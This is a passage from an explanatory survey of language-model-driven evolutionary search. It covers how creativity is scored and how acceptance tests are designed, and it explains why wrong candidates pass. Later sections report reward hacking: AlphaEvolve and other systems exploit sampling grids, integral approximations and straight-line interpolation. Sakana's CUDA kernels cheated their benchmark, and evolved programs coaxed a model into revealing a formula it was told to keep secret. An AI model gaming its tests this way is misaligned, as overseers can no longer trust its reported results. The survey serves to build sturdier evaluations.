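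Georgiev and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and they don't report how often mixed runs did better. Results of an evolutionary search vary a good deal by chance, so the effect may be smaller than it looked. Price is a separate reason to use cheap models. The cheap model in their experiments cost about a fifteenth as much as the expensive one per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token, and on the inequality problem it needed about twice as many calls. But on a harder problem about Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, and a low price per call doesn't help if a model has almost no chance of producing the idea.

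### Withholding part of the task

Even with these remedies, a detailed task description still pulls the model toward similar proposals. Xu and colleagues tried to weaken this effect by withholding the description until the model had chosen an idea. The model first reads a short context, searches the scientific literature and picks one paper with one mechanism to borrow. It then sees the full task and writes the code, which the task's own test runs and scores.

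The experiment used five models (two versions of DeepSeek-V4, two of GLM-5, and Kimi-K3) on 12 tasks from biology, spacecraft trajectories, machine learning and neuroscience. Each combination of task, model and amount of information produced 112 proposals. The amount of information, in bits, is how much easier the context makes it for small language models to predict the full task description. In one task, the program must rank genes by how strongly their activity forms a spatial pattern across a slice of tissue. An 11-bit context mentions only samples on a grid and features that vary across it. A 22-bit context names the problem as detecting spatially variable genes, which points to the existing methods.

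To compare the proposals, they used a formula that Simonton had developed for human creativity:

creativity = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Here p is the probability that the same model, with the same context and prompt, produces the idea again. A language model groups equivalent proposals, and p is the size of a proposal's group divided by 112. The usefulness u is the improvement over an existing method's score, divided by the largest improvement that any candidate achieved in the experiments, with a minimum of zero. The term v is another model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly prior knowledge suggested that the idea would work.

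In practice they replace 1 − p with 1 − log g / log 112, where g is the size of the group. Under the plain formula, an idea that appears once scores 0.99 and one that appears 11 times scores 0.90. On the logarithmic scale, the same ideas score 1 and 0.49.

For example, a candidate for the gene task might score 0.906, where the existing method scores 0.853 and the best program described in the paper scores 0.918. If no other candidate did better, u is 0.053/0.065, or 0.82. If three of the 112 proposals share the candidate's idea, its originality is 0.77, and if the judge sets v at 0.3, its non-obviousness is 0.7. Its creativity is then 0.77 × 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.44. If the judge had found the idea fairly obvious and set v at 0.9, its creativity would be 0.06.

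The table compares limited information with the full description under the same prompt, and with three prompts from earlier work. Creativity and usefulness are averages over the top 1% of proposals, and the other two columns are over all of them.

| Method | Creativity | Usefulness | Originality | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.955 | 0.713 |
| Full description | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.926 | 0.609 |
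| Search for analogies | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.914 | 0.492 |
| Search across fields | 0.369 | 0.531 | 0.871 | 0.263 |
| Search for any helpful paper | 0.117 | 0.530 | 0.598 | 0.104 |

Giving the model less information raised the creativity score from 0.462 to 0.530, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so this gap alone is weak evidence. The rise in non-obviousness is much clearer. Usefulness hardly differs between the methods, and the method with the lowest creativity score has the second or third most useful top proposals. Differences in creativity score here mostly reflect how strange the ideas are, since they work about equally well. The prompt in the first two rows also names a scientific field to search, which probably explains why originality stays high even with the full description.

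Unusual proposals still have to be tested, and running every program takes time. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to read a program and predict whether it was worth running. They used 40,733 proposals with known scores and trained the model to rank the top 5% above the rest, ignoring the order within each group. On 5,783 other proposals for the same tasks, the model could discard half of them and keep 82% of the top 5% by usefulness, or 79% of the top 5% by creativity. Discarding at random would have kept 50%. Language models that were prompted rather than trained to judge the programs did worse, even when they saw the results of four similar proposals.

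With this screening, the same number of tests finds about 1.6 times as many top proposals. But the screener was trained on roughly 3,400 tested proposals per task, so a team starting a new task would have to run many tests before the screening could save any.

Adding both steps to an existing search system called SimpleTES improved the final scores on all five tasks tried. The score rose from 0.906 to 0.918 on the gene task and from 0.629 to 0.679 on an anomaly detection task. These scores are better evidence of practical value than the creativity score because they come from the tasks' own tests. Each step also helped by itself on the two tasks where the researchers tested the steps separately.

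### What the creativity score measures

p measures only how rare an idea is for the model, so an idea that appears once in 112 proposals may still be in a textbook. In these experiments, every idea starts from a published paper by design, so only its transfer to the task can be new. Rarity also depends on the context. If the context describes only samples on a grid, the model may seldom propose a method that every geneticist would name at once.

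The grouping is also shaky. Five researchers with PhD-level training judged 150 pairs of proposals. They agreed with the model on 84% of the pairs it had grouped together, but on only 73% of those it had kept apart. An average originality of 0.955 implies that at least about 70% of the proposals are alone in their group. If people would call a quarter of the separated pairs the same idea, the true groups could be far larger and the true originality far lower. How much lower depends on how the pairs were chosen. The error may affect all methods alike.

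Model judges, such as the one that sets v, have known biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* lists several, including a preference for longer answers and for text the judge can easily predict. A borrowed name may also make an idea look less obvious than it is. The winning anomaly detector takes its mechanism from a theory of superconductors, but the program itself combines two conflicting scores with an oscillating correction. The formula can't show whether the physics contributed anything.

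To check the model's ratings, the researchers had five PhD-level evaluators rate 150 successful proposals without knowing which method had produced them. The evaluators' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.56, a moderate agreement. Each proposal got only one human rating, so agreement among the experts is unknown. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated proposals made from limited information at 3.64 for non-obviousness and those from the search for analogies at 2.97. This supports the claim that limiting information yields less obvious ideas than searching for analogies. The experts didn't rate proposals made with the full description, so the evidence for the effect of withholding information still rests on the model's ratings.

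## What an acceptance test must do for the loop to work

An unusual proposal is useful only if the loop can detect that it works. For the loop to do this thousands of times, its acceptance test must run without a person, use little enough time and compute for that many tries, give the same candidate the same score each time, distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, and reflect the quality its designer wants.

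### What fails when a condition is missing

Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve customers, *Quantify the optimization target*, says that the system cannot search on a quality that a person has to judge. A person who needs two minutes per candidate would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, to judge 10,000 of them, and would probably judge the last ones by a different standard from the first. Where only human judgment will do, the guide suggests showing an expert many pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a scoring formula to those choices. Such a formula is reliable only for candidates that resemble the ones the expert compared. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim for applications such as travel planning and clinical notes, where ratings from real users are too scarce or too slow to guide a search.

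The computing time per test matters because a rare success takes many tries. At one hour per test, a 1-in-10,000 success takes 10,000 hours on average, or nearly 14 months on a single machine. Google Cloud recommends about ten minutes or less per test. Google DeepMind considers around 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates while FunSearch needed millions. That work has to be split across many machines running in parallel, though, because an evolutionary search can't build on a candidate until it has been scored. In *AI-Driven Research for Databases*, Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026) call the test the key obstacle to using such searches on databases, because the search produces hundreds of candidates unsupervised and depends on fast, accurate feedback.

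A test that gives the same candidate different scores can favor candidates that were merely lucky. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally fast, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of the 1,000 timings will look about 3.2% better than the average, and the search will keep that program as the best. A later program that really is 2% faster will then score worse about nine times in ten. Repeating each measurement and retesting the winners both reduce the error. If the test involves random numbers, using the same ones every time makes the score repeatable, but a candidate may do well only with those numbers.

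A test that only accepts or rejects gives no credit for partial progress. With such a test, the program that needed ten improvements would take 10^20 tries instead of about 1,000.

If the score doesn't track the desired quality, more searching can make the results worse, because the search moves toward whatever the test overrates. *Janus* (2026) gives an example with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. Measuring variants in the laboratory is expensive, so a model trained on variants close to the natural protein predicted their brightness instead. As the search moved further from those training variants, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness of the selected variants fell to about 2.9.

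### What the different kinds of test guarantee

| Kind of test | What acceptance guarantees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of a construction | The object has the stated property | Whether a better object exists |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Unit tests | The program gives the right result on the tested inputs | All other inputs |
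| Simulator | The candidate does well in the simulation | Whether the real system behaves the same way |
| Measured running time | The program was this fast on one machine with one set of inputs | Other machines, other inputs and measurement error |
| Language model as judge | One model rated the candidate highly under one prompt | Whether a competent person would agree |

The exact check and the proof checker settle their questions conclusively. The other four tests provide evidence from a sample, so their value depends on how well the sample represents later use.

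Many practical tests combine several kinds of check. Running time means little without unit tests, because a program that does nothing runs fast. Google Cloud advises against using a language model's rating directly as the score, because such ratings are slow, noisy and easy for the search to exploit. AlphaEvolve can still use these ratings for qualities that are hard to put into a formula, like a program's simplicity. This is less risky when another test checks whether the program works, because a wrong rating can then lead to a less simple program or a lost candidate, but it doesn't let a broken program through.

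### A complete test for 26 circles

A tutorial from Google Cloud uses a problem whose whole test fits on a page. The task is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The candidate is a program that returns 26 centres and radii. The model may rewrite only a marked part of the code, and the scoring lies outside it. A version of the test in Python could look like this:

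```
from itertools import combinations
from math import dist, inf

def score(circles, tol=1e-9):          # 26 triples: x, y, radius
    if len(circles) != 26:
        return -inf
    for x, y, r in circles:            # inside the square?
        if not (r >= 0 and r - tol <= x <= 1 - r + tol
                       and r - tol <= y <= 1 - r + tol):
            return -inf
    for (x, y, r), (u, v, s) in combinations(circles, 2):
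        if not dist((x, y), (u, v)) >= r + s - tol:   # no overlap?
            return -inf
    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles)
```

The first loop checks that every circle lies inside the square. The second checks that, for each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres is at least the sum of the radii. A valid packing scores the sum of its radii, and an invalid one scores minus infinity. Google Cloud's version also returns an explanation of what went wrong, which goes back to the model so that it can avoid the mistake in later candidates.

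The test uses the clumsy `if not ... >=` because a faulty program can return NaN ("not a number"), and in Python the comparisons used here are always false for NaN. The more natural `if distance < r + s` would therefore never reject NaN.

The tutorial's starting program is poor. It puts one circle in the middle, 8 in a ring and 16 in a larger ring that doesn't fit into the square. It then moves those 16 inside, 0.01 from a wall, which limits their radii to 0.01. It never chooses a place for the 26th, which ends up in a corner. Early candidates typically score between 0.8 and 1.0, while five rows of five equal circles score 2.5, and adding a small circle in one of the gaps raises this to 2.541. AlphaEvolve improved the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

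The tolerance `tol` is necessary because computers round numbers. Two circles that touch exactly may appear to overlap by around 10^-17, and a strict test would reject the whole packing. But a tolerance also inflates the score. If the test allows overlaps up to t, every radius can grow by t/2, which adds 13t to the sum. This gain is negligible when t is a billionth, but when t is a thousandth it is 0.013, about seven times AlphaEvolve's improvement.

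A record therefore needs a recheck without tolerance. The first step is to shrink every radius by t and see whether the smaller sum still beats the old record. Shrinking removes all the overlaps the tolerance allowed and lowers the sum by at most 26t. The second step is to repeat the checks with exact fractions. This needs no rounding, because every number in Python's usual format equals some fraction exactly, and comparing squared distances avoids the square root. Some margins are small enough for this to matter. For example, another of AlphaEvolve's records lowered a value from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

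Another option is to make the candidates exact before testing them. When AlphaEvolve searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, Google DeepMind's test rounded every number in a candidate to the nearest whole or half number and checked the result. Georgiev and colleagues used a similar method on a problem about how often a set of points can lie on a set of lines. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't determine whether a point lies exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction rules out some arrangements of points and lines, which makes the search space smaller.

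### Scores for near misses

The circle test ranks valid packings but treats all invalid ones alike. That is enough when valid packings are easy to find. When no one has found a valid solution, only a test that scores invalid attempts can guide the search.

Georgiev and colleagues tried to find out whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching pairs out of 21, doesn't increase when a change nearly closes a gap. If 20 pairs touch, the score is the same whether the last two cylinders are a thousandth of a radius or a full radius apart. Exact contact is also so unlikely in computer arithmetic that most candidates would score zero.

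They used the distances instead. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their central axes are 2 apart, so for each pair they squared the difference between 2 and the actual distance, then added up the results. A total of zero means every pair touches. A gap of a thousandth adds 0.000001 to the total and a gap of 1 adds 1, so every small improvement lowers the total. They report that this made the search faster and more successful. In two hours AlphaEvolve got the total down to about 10^-23, which means no distance was off by more than a few trillionths.

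Mathematicians already knew that seven such cylinders exist. The team that proved it needed about four months of computing for one solution and one month for another. This comparison makes AlphaEvolve look somewhat better than it should, because its result still has a tiny error and so is not a proof. Georgiev and colleagues say that similar techniques could turn it into one.

With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve never got the error below 0.003. If that error were spread evenly over the 28 pairs, each distance would be off by only about a hundredth of a radius, and a picture would seem to show eight touching cylinders. There is reason to doubt that such an arrangement exists, because it would have to satisfy more conditions than it has degrees of freedom. Not counting movements of the whole arrangement, n cylinders have 4n − 6 degrees of freedom and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 conditions, one for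 each pair. Seven cylinders have 22 degrees of freedom and 21 conditions, while eight have 26 and 28.

A failed attempt with a good score isn't always close to a solution. Another problem given to AlphaEvolve was to place 17 points, with no three in a line, so that no six of them form the corners of a convex hexagon (one without dents). The score was the number of such hexagons. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with just one, but mathematicians have proved that every set of 17 points with no three in a line contains at least one.

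Partial credit also requires deciding how to rank a wrong candidate against a right one. Google Cloud's advice on this is not quite consistent. *Quantify the optimization target* says that a wrong candidate should get a failure score however fast or cheap it is, but *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, and penalties that shrink as a candidate gets closer to satisfying a constraint. If the penalties are too small, a fast program with one error can outrank a slower correct one, but if every failure gets the same score, the search can't favor a candidate with one error over one with fifty.

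Georgiev and colleagues worked on the problem of choosing as many whole numbers from 1 to N as possible so that the product of any two, plus 1, is divisible by a square larger than 1. Their score was the share of numbers chosen minus the number of pairs that break the rule. The share can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score is valid. The score also ranks invalid sets, since a set with 3 bad pairs scores higher than one with 30.

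### Cheap tests before costly ones

If the full test is slow, a quick one can remove most of the candidates first. Suppose the full test takes an hour per candidate, while a quick check takes one second and passes 5% of candidates. Running the full test on 10,000 candidates takes 10,000 hours. Running the quick check first reduces the total to about 503 hours, including less than three for the check itself. Even if the check wrongly removes 30% of the good candidates, finding each success takes about a fourteenth of the testing time it did before.

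AlphaEvolve supports such a cascade. It first runs each candidate on a small scale to catch faulty programs, then on test cases of increasing difficulty, and a candidate advances only if it has done well enough so far. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI in computer systems research, proposes a longer sequence that starts with a simple cost formula, continues with increasingly detailed simulators and an emulator, and ends with the real system.

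The early tests in a cascade can be crude, because a bad candidate that passes them still has to pass the full test. Consistently rejecting one kind of good candidate is a more serious error. If the first stage uses only short lists, it will always reject a sorting program that is slow on short lists but excellent on long ones, and generating more candidates won't help.

A quick test can also become less accurate during the search, as the brightness predictor did. *Janus* therefore evolves the evaluator together with the algorithm instead of training it once and freezing it. Any such approach still needs some slow measurements, because only they can show where the quick test is wrong, and the time saved depends on how many are needed.

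### Several scores at once

A faster program may use more memory, and a cheaper schedule may be less reliable. The simplest way to handle several goals is to add them up with weights, but the weights can be misleading. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had programs rearrange tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. Their score was 0.5 × (share reused) + 0.5 × 1/(1 + running time). Although the two weights are equal, the effect of a threefold speed-up depends on the starting time. Cutting the running time from 30 seconds to 10 raises the score as much as 6 percentage points more reuse would, while cutting it from 1 second to a third of a second is worth 25 percentage points.

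A search can avoid weighting the scores by keeping every candidate that no other candidate beats on all of them. This rule works only with a few scores, because more candidates tend to pass as scores are added. Among 1,000 candidates with random, unrelated scores, the rule keeps an average of about 7 with two scores, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Google Cloud recommends using three to five scores.

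Google DeepMind found that even when only one score mattered, optimising several often improved the result on that score. It suggests this happens because programs that excel on different measures tend to be built differently, so the model sees more varied examples in its prompt.

### Which problems in computer systems research fit

Cheng and colleagues argue that research on the performance of computer systems meets these conditions unusually well. A researcher can test whether a new scheduling rule is faster by running it on typical work and measuring the time, often with a simulator that already exists. In a brief survey of leading conferences, more than a third of the papers had an algorithm for improving performance as their main contribution. Cheng and colleagues tried 11 such problems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve.

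One problem is deciding when a cloud computing customer with a deadline should use a spare machine, pay full price for a regular one, or wait. Providers rent out spare machines at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take them back at any moment, and every change of machine takes set-up time. The best published rule compares the work done with the time elapsed and, if the job is behind schedule, uses any spare machine available. This can waste time on machines that the provider takes back almost at once.

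The test was the simulator from the paper that had introduced this rule. It replayed records of when spare machines had been available and measured the average saving, and any rule that missed a deadline was invalid. The 400 rounds of search took five hours and cost less than $20. The best rule appeared in round 389. It saved 7% more on average than the best published rule, and up to 16.7% more on individual records. It tracks how stable the recent supply has been, and if the supply looks unreliable and there is time to spare, it waits instead of taking a machine it will soon lose.

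During the search, the test used 30% of the records, to make it harder for a rule to fit quirks of particular records. The final figures come from the full set, which seems to include that 30%, so the gain on new records could be somewhat smaller. In a separate experiment, a test with only one pattern of availability led to rules that did worse on other patterns.

Cheng and colleagues expect the method to work when the model has to change only a small, separate piece of code, such as a scheduler or a load balancer. It is a poor fit for consensus protocols, which keep many machines in agreement and depend on the interplay of several components. It also works badly where correctness is hard to check. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily rewritten database query still gives the same results as the original, whereas a load balancer is easy to check because every copy of a service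 gives the same answer to a request. The method is also a poor fit for problems where tests are very slow, such as training a model on thousands of processors. They see little to gain from a language model if existing optimisation software can solve the problem directly.

Their results were mixed even on problems they considered suitable. A method for compressing a language model's weights was 14.2% worse than the baseline on a measure of prediction quality, at a similar size. In one version of a database scheduling problem, the search only rediscovered the best published rule, which the model had probably seen in training.

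The size of the successes is also uncertain, because the paper's text and its summary table don't always agree. In the text, a program that distributes work among processors is 5 times as fast as the earlier version, but in the table it is twice as fast. For another version of the database problem, the improvement is 34% in one place and 20% in the other. Different students ran the experiments with different settings, which may explain some of the discrepancies. In the team's December 2025 report on ten problems and three search programs, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) now put the speed-up in load balancing at 13 times and the savings in cloud scheduling at 35%.

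The time and cost figures in *Barbarians at the Gate* cover only the automated search, not the work of specifying each problem and setting up its test, which typically took the researchers between a few hours and a few days.

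## Outputs that pass the test and are still wrong

A test can meet all these conditions and still accept some wrong candidates. How much harm they do depends on how rare the right ones are. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right and f the chance that a wrong candidate passes, and suppose for now that right candidates always pass. Of N candidates, about pN are right, and all of them pass. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and about (1 − p)fN of those pass too. The share of accepted candidates that are right is therefore

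p / (p + (1 − p)f)

For a million candidates, the formula gives:

| Chance of being right, p | Chance that a wrong one passes, f | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 | 1 | 99% |

In the second row, the test stops 99% of wrong candidates, yet nearly everything it accepts is wrong. A test must be stricter when success is rarer. As a rule of thumb, f must be about as small as p for half the accepted candidates to be right, and about a hundredth of p for 99% of them to be right. More tries don't change the share that are right, because they add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion, so N cancels out of the formula.

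Real tests also reject some right candidates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. If a right candidate passes with probability τ, the share of passing candidates that are right becomes τp / (τp + (1 − p)f). If the test in the first row rejected half of the right candidates, this share would fall from 50% to 34%. Wrongly rejecting a candidate usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because the loop can try again. With only one try, however, a right candidate that is rejected is lost. In data on software repairs that Iyengar analysed, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of the faults with a single attempt each, and filtering those attempts through a language model lowered this to 25.1%.

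The third row of the table also requires a value of f that is hard to establish. A team can estimate f by running the test on candidates it knows to be wrong. By the same 3/n limit that applies to a run of failures, showing that f is below one in a million takes three million such candidates with no false acceptances. The candidates would also have to resemble the wrong ones that the search will produce. Hardly anyone has such a collection. An exact check doesn't need one, because its strictness follows from how it works.

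### Unit tests that miss errors

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured false acceptance on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a limited set of unit tests, and later versions of both sets add many more. The researchers had models write at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and used the extended tests to check which of those were correct.

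The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single try, so they could not match GPT-4o no matter how many times they tried. Most of the errors were mundane. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The limited tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

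The researchers then asked how many tries to make if a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one that passes loses C points. If a share q of the accepted programs is right, accepting one earns q − (1 − q)C on average, which is positive only if q is above C/(C + 1). At C = 4, more than 80% must be right. With that penalty, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they show, even though they left out the cost of computing. Across the settings, the best number was often below 10, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

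Although N cancels out, the number of tries still matters because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the test lets through 1% of wrong programs, and a model solves half the tasks with a 50% chance per try and the other half with a 0.01% chance. Of the programs accepted at the first try, 97% are right, since nearly all of them are for easy tasks. After ten tries, almost no easy tasks are left, and only about 1% of the programs accepted from then on are right.

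The share of wrong acceptances rose more slowly for Code Llama than for Llama 3.1, so the best number of tries could be much higher when errors do little harm. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Some tasks also don't specify how to handle unusual inputs, so a few of the "wrong" programs may follow a reasonable reading of the task.

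Iyengar's follow-up found that in released HumanEval results for 17 models, the chance that a wrong program passes the limited tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who looked at how many accepted programs are wrong, while Iyengar looked at how many wrong programs get accepted. For example, if a strong model is right 85% of the time, 95% of its accepted programs are right even at the 31% rate, compared with 88% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has the 1.5% rate. Since f depends on the model, a team has to measure it again whenever it changes models.

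Both analyses use old models, and the evidence for recent coding agents is more anecdotal. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in a new benchmark's tests. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work, and in all but one case the auditors had at first blamed the model. In one case, three models gave exactly the same currency figures, which differed from the reference answer because the reference included a scale factor that was missing from the task description. The 24 to 2 ratio doesn't show that false acceptances are rare, because people investigate when a good model fails a test but have less reason to when it passes.

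### When more search makes the result worse

More tries on a single problem don't change the share of right candidates when the test is pass/fail, but they can lower it when the test gives a score. The search keeps the highest-scoring candidate, which may be the one whose score is most wrong. This is called over-optimisation. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and colleagues of how optimising against a learned stand-in for quality can degrade true performance. The search for brighter fluorescent proteins had the same problem.

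A simple numerical example shows when wrong outputs pass the test. Suppose the candidates' quality follows a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The test measures quality perfectly, except that one candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault and gets 1,000 points although it is worthless.

| Tries | Average quality of the best real candidate | Chance that a faulty score wins | Average true quality of the winner |
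|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 100 | 85 | 1% | 84 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 10% | 84 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 63% | 36 |
| 100,000 | 104 | almost 100% | 0 |

The winner's true quality peaks at about 86 after a few hundred tries and then collapses, while its score keeps rising. Someone who watches only the score will think the results are still improving.

Rare, large errors in the test do much more damage than ordinary measurement error. If quality and the test's random error followed bell curves of equal width, picking the highest-scoring candidate would still give about 71% of the improvement a perfect test would give, however many candidates were tried. A quick trial of the test on a hundred candidates is unlikely to reveal the rare, large errors.

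Iyengar proves that when a loop submits its highest-scoring candidate, the chance that this candidate is right approaches the share of right candidates among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates. On maths questions, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many automatic judges was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected. On graduate-level science questions, the same scoring method was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than using a single accept-or-reject judgment. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a theoretical result consistent with this: when the score is imperfect, the average quality of the best of N candidates may stop improving as N grows.

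### Loopholes that a search finds

In the model above, faulty scores appear only by chance. An evolutionary search finds them faster because it builds on candidates with inflated scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such candidate can dominate the choice of examples and make the rest of the search worthless.

Exploiting a fault in the score is usually called reward hacking. It requires no intent to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which very different search and learning methods produced similar exploits, which suggests that the cause lies in the score.

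Georgiev and colleagues ran into several loopholes in their mathematical experiments. Some arose when a function had to be positive everywhere but the test checked it only at certain points. For example, if the test checks x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them and is negative on half the interval. A finer grid makes such failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. They can be ruled out by limiting the function's slope and requiring a minimum value at the checked points. If the slope never exceeds L and the checked points are h apart, every point is within h/2 of a checked one, so the function can be at most Lh/2 lower there. A value of at least Lh/2 at every checked point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. The cosine would fail this stricter test,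 because its slope reaches about 63, which makes the required minimum about 3.14, and its value never exceeds 1.

They repaired another test with the same idea. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of links, and the answer is a known curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The test joined the points with straight lines and gave a better score for a smaller area underneath. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two of its points can run below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its area came out smaller than the true minimum. The repaired test replaced the straight lines with lines that can never run below the curve, and the search then converged to the correct answer.

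In the researchers' first experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the test approximated an integral numerically. The search always produced wildly irregular functions that exploited the approximation to get impossibly high scores. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, for which the integral reduces to a sum.

In one test, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden formula by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The model had instructions never to reveal the formula, but certain questions made it repeat the formula in its answer, and the top-scoring programs were soon the ones that got it to do this fastest. The researchers then restricted the model's answers to "yes" and "no", which closed the loophole, though many of the answers were wrong.

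Users of AlphaEvolve interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describe loopholes as common and very hard to foresee. One evolved program redefined what the length of a list means. Before a run starts, a second model criticises the test using a list of known tricks. It catches many of the common tricks, but new ones still often appear during the search.

In the network problem, an impossible score revealed the fault because the true optimum was known. In open problems the optimum is unknown, so people have to guess which scores are implausible. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a search with Gemini 3.5 Flash for a cloud scheduling program. The best genuine programs scored around 0.01, while programs that used the test itself to pick their answers usually scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This cap would also have discarded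 any genuine program that scored that high, and it doesn't catch exploits that score lower.

A test can still have loopholes when other researchers reuse it. *AgentDiscover* (2026) found and corrected exploitable faults in several tests from earlier work on automated discovery. Some published scores may therefore be too high, though the searches that produced them didn't necessarily exploit the faults.

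### Speedups that had to be revised

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that uses language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common machine learning operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had noticed a problem: the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation, so some of the kernels were bogus. Sakana AI apologised to its readers, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its results, according to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

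Lange, Sun and colleagues published a revision in September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for such programs. The average speedup was 3.13 times, and some kernels that passed KernelBench's checks appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast as the original. After the team excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times, which is still a substantial gain.

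The faults in KernelBench were fairly ordinary. It tested each task with only one input size, and in some tasks the output hardly changed with the input, so a program could skip part of the work and still give a result close enough to pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the tests filled the inputs with random numbers but didn't vary their shape or layout in memory. The tests accepted a kernel that lacked a necessary safeguard between parallel threads. Random inputs can make testing seem more thorough than it is, because even a thousand random inputs of the same shape don't show whether a kernel works on other shapes.

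Lange and colleagues built a replacement that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision by Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the original benchmark, also tightens the tests and adds a guideline for checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible. For instance, a kernel that seems to move data faster than the chip's memory can deliver it must be skipping some of the work.

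### Winners that were only lucky

The top-scoring output can be wrong even when it exploits no loophole in the test. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for good agent designs, which are programs that call a language model several times and combine the answers, for example by having one call check another. They compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, two systems that evolve such programs, with independent sampling of about 50 designs. The programs used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer questions from the AIME maths competition.

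Each search scored a design by running it three times on the 2024 questions. The researchers then ran the winners on the 2025 questions. Every winner's accuracy dropped by more than 10%, and all of them did worse than a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is used. The majority vote's accuracy dropped by only about 5%, probably because the 2025 questions were harder.

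Luck can explain much of the difference. The researchers estimate that each question needs about 60 runs to bring the standard deviation of the measured accuracy down to half a percentage point. With three runs, it would be about 2.2 points. If 50 designs were all equally good, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. If the reported drops are in percentage points, as they seem to be, 5 points from luck and 5 points from harder questions would roughly account for them.

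To check this, the researchers ran each winning design ten times. The designs' accuracy on the 2024 questions was lower than the searches had recorded, and an apparent ranking of the search methods disappeared. Independent sampling had seemed to do best, but after ten runs the chance that ShinkaEvolve's design beats the sampled one was 49%.

Sixty runs per question for every design would cost more than 20 times as much as three. In a cascade, only the best fifth of the designs get the extra runs, which the researchers estimate costs half as much as giving them to every design. They also stopped choosing the winner by its average, which can favour an erratic design, and instead estimated how likely a single run of each design was to beat a single run of all the others. With both changes, independent sampling found a design that did better on the 2025 questions than any of the earlier winners.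 It was about as good as a majority vote of ten, which requires no search.

### Repairs

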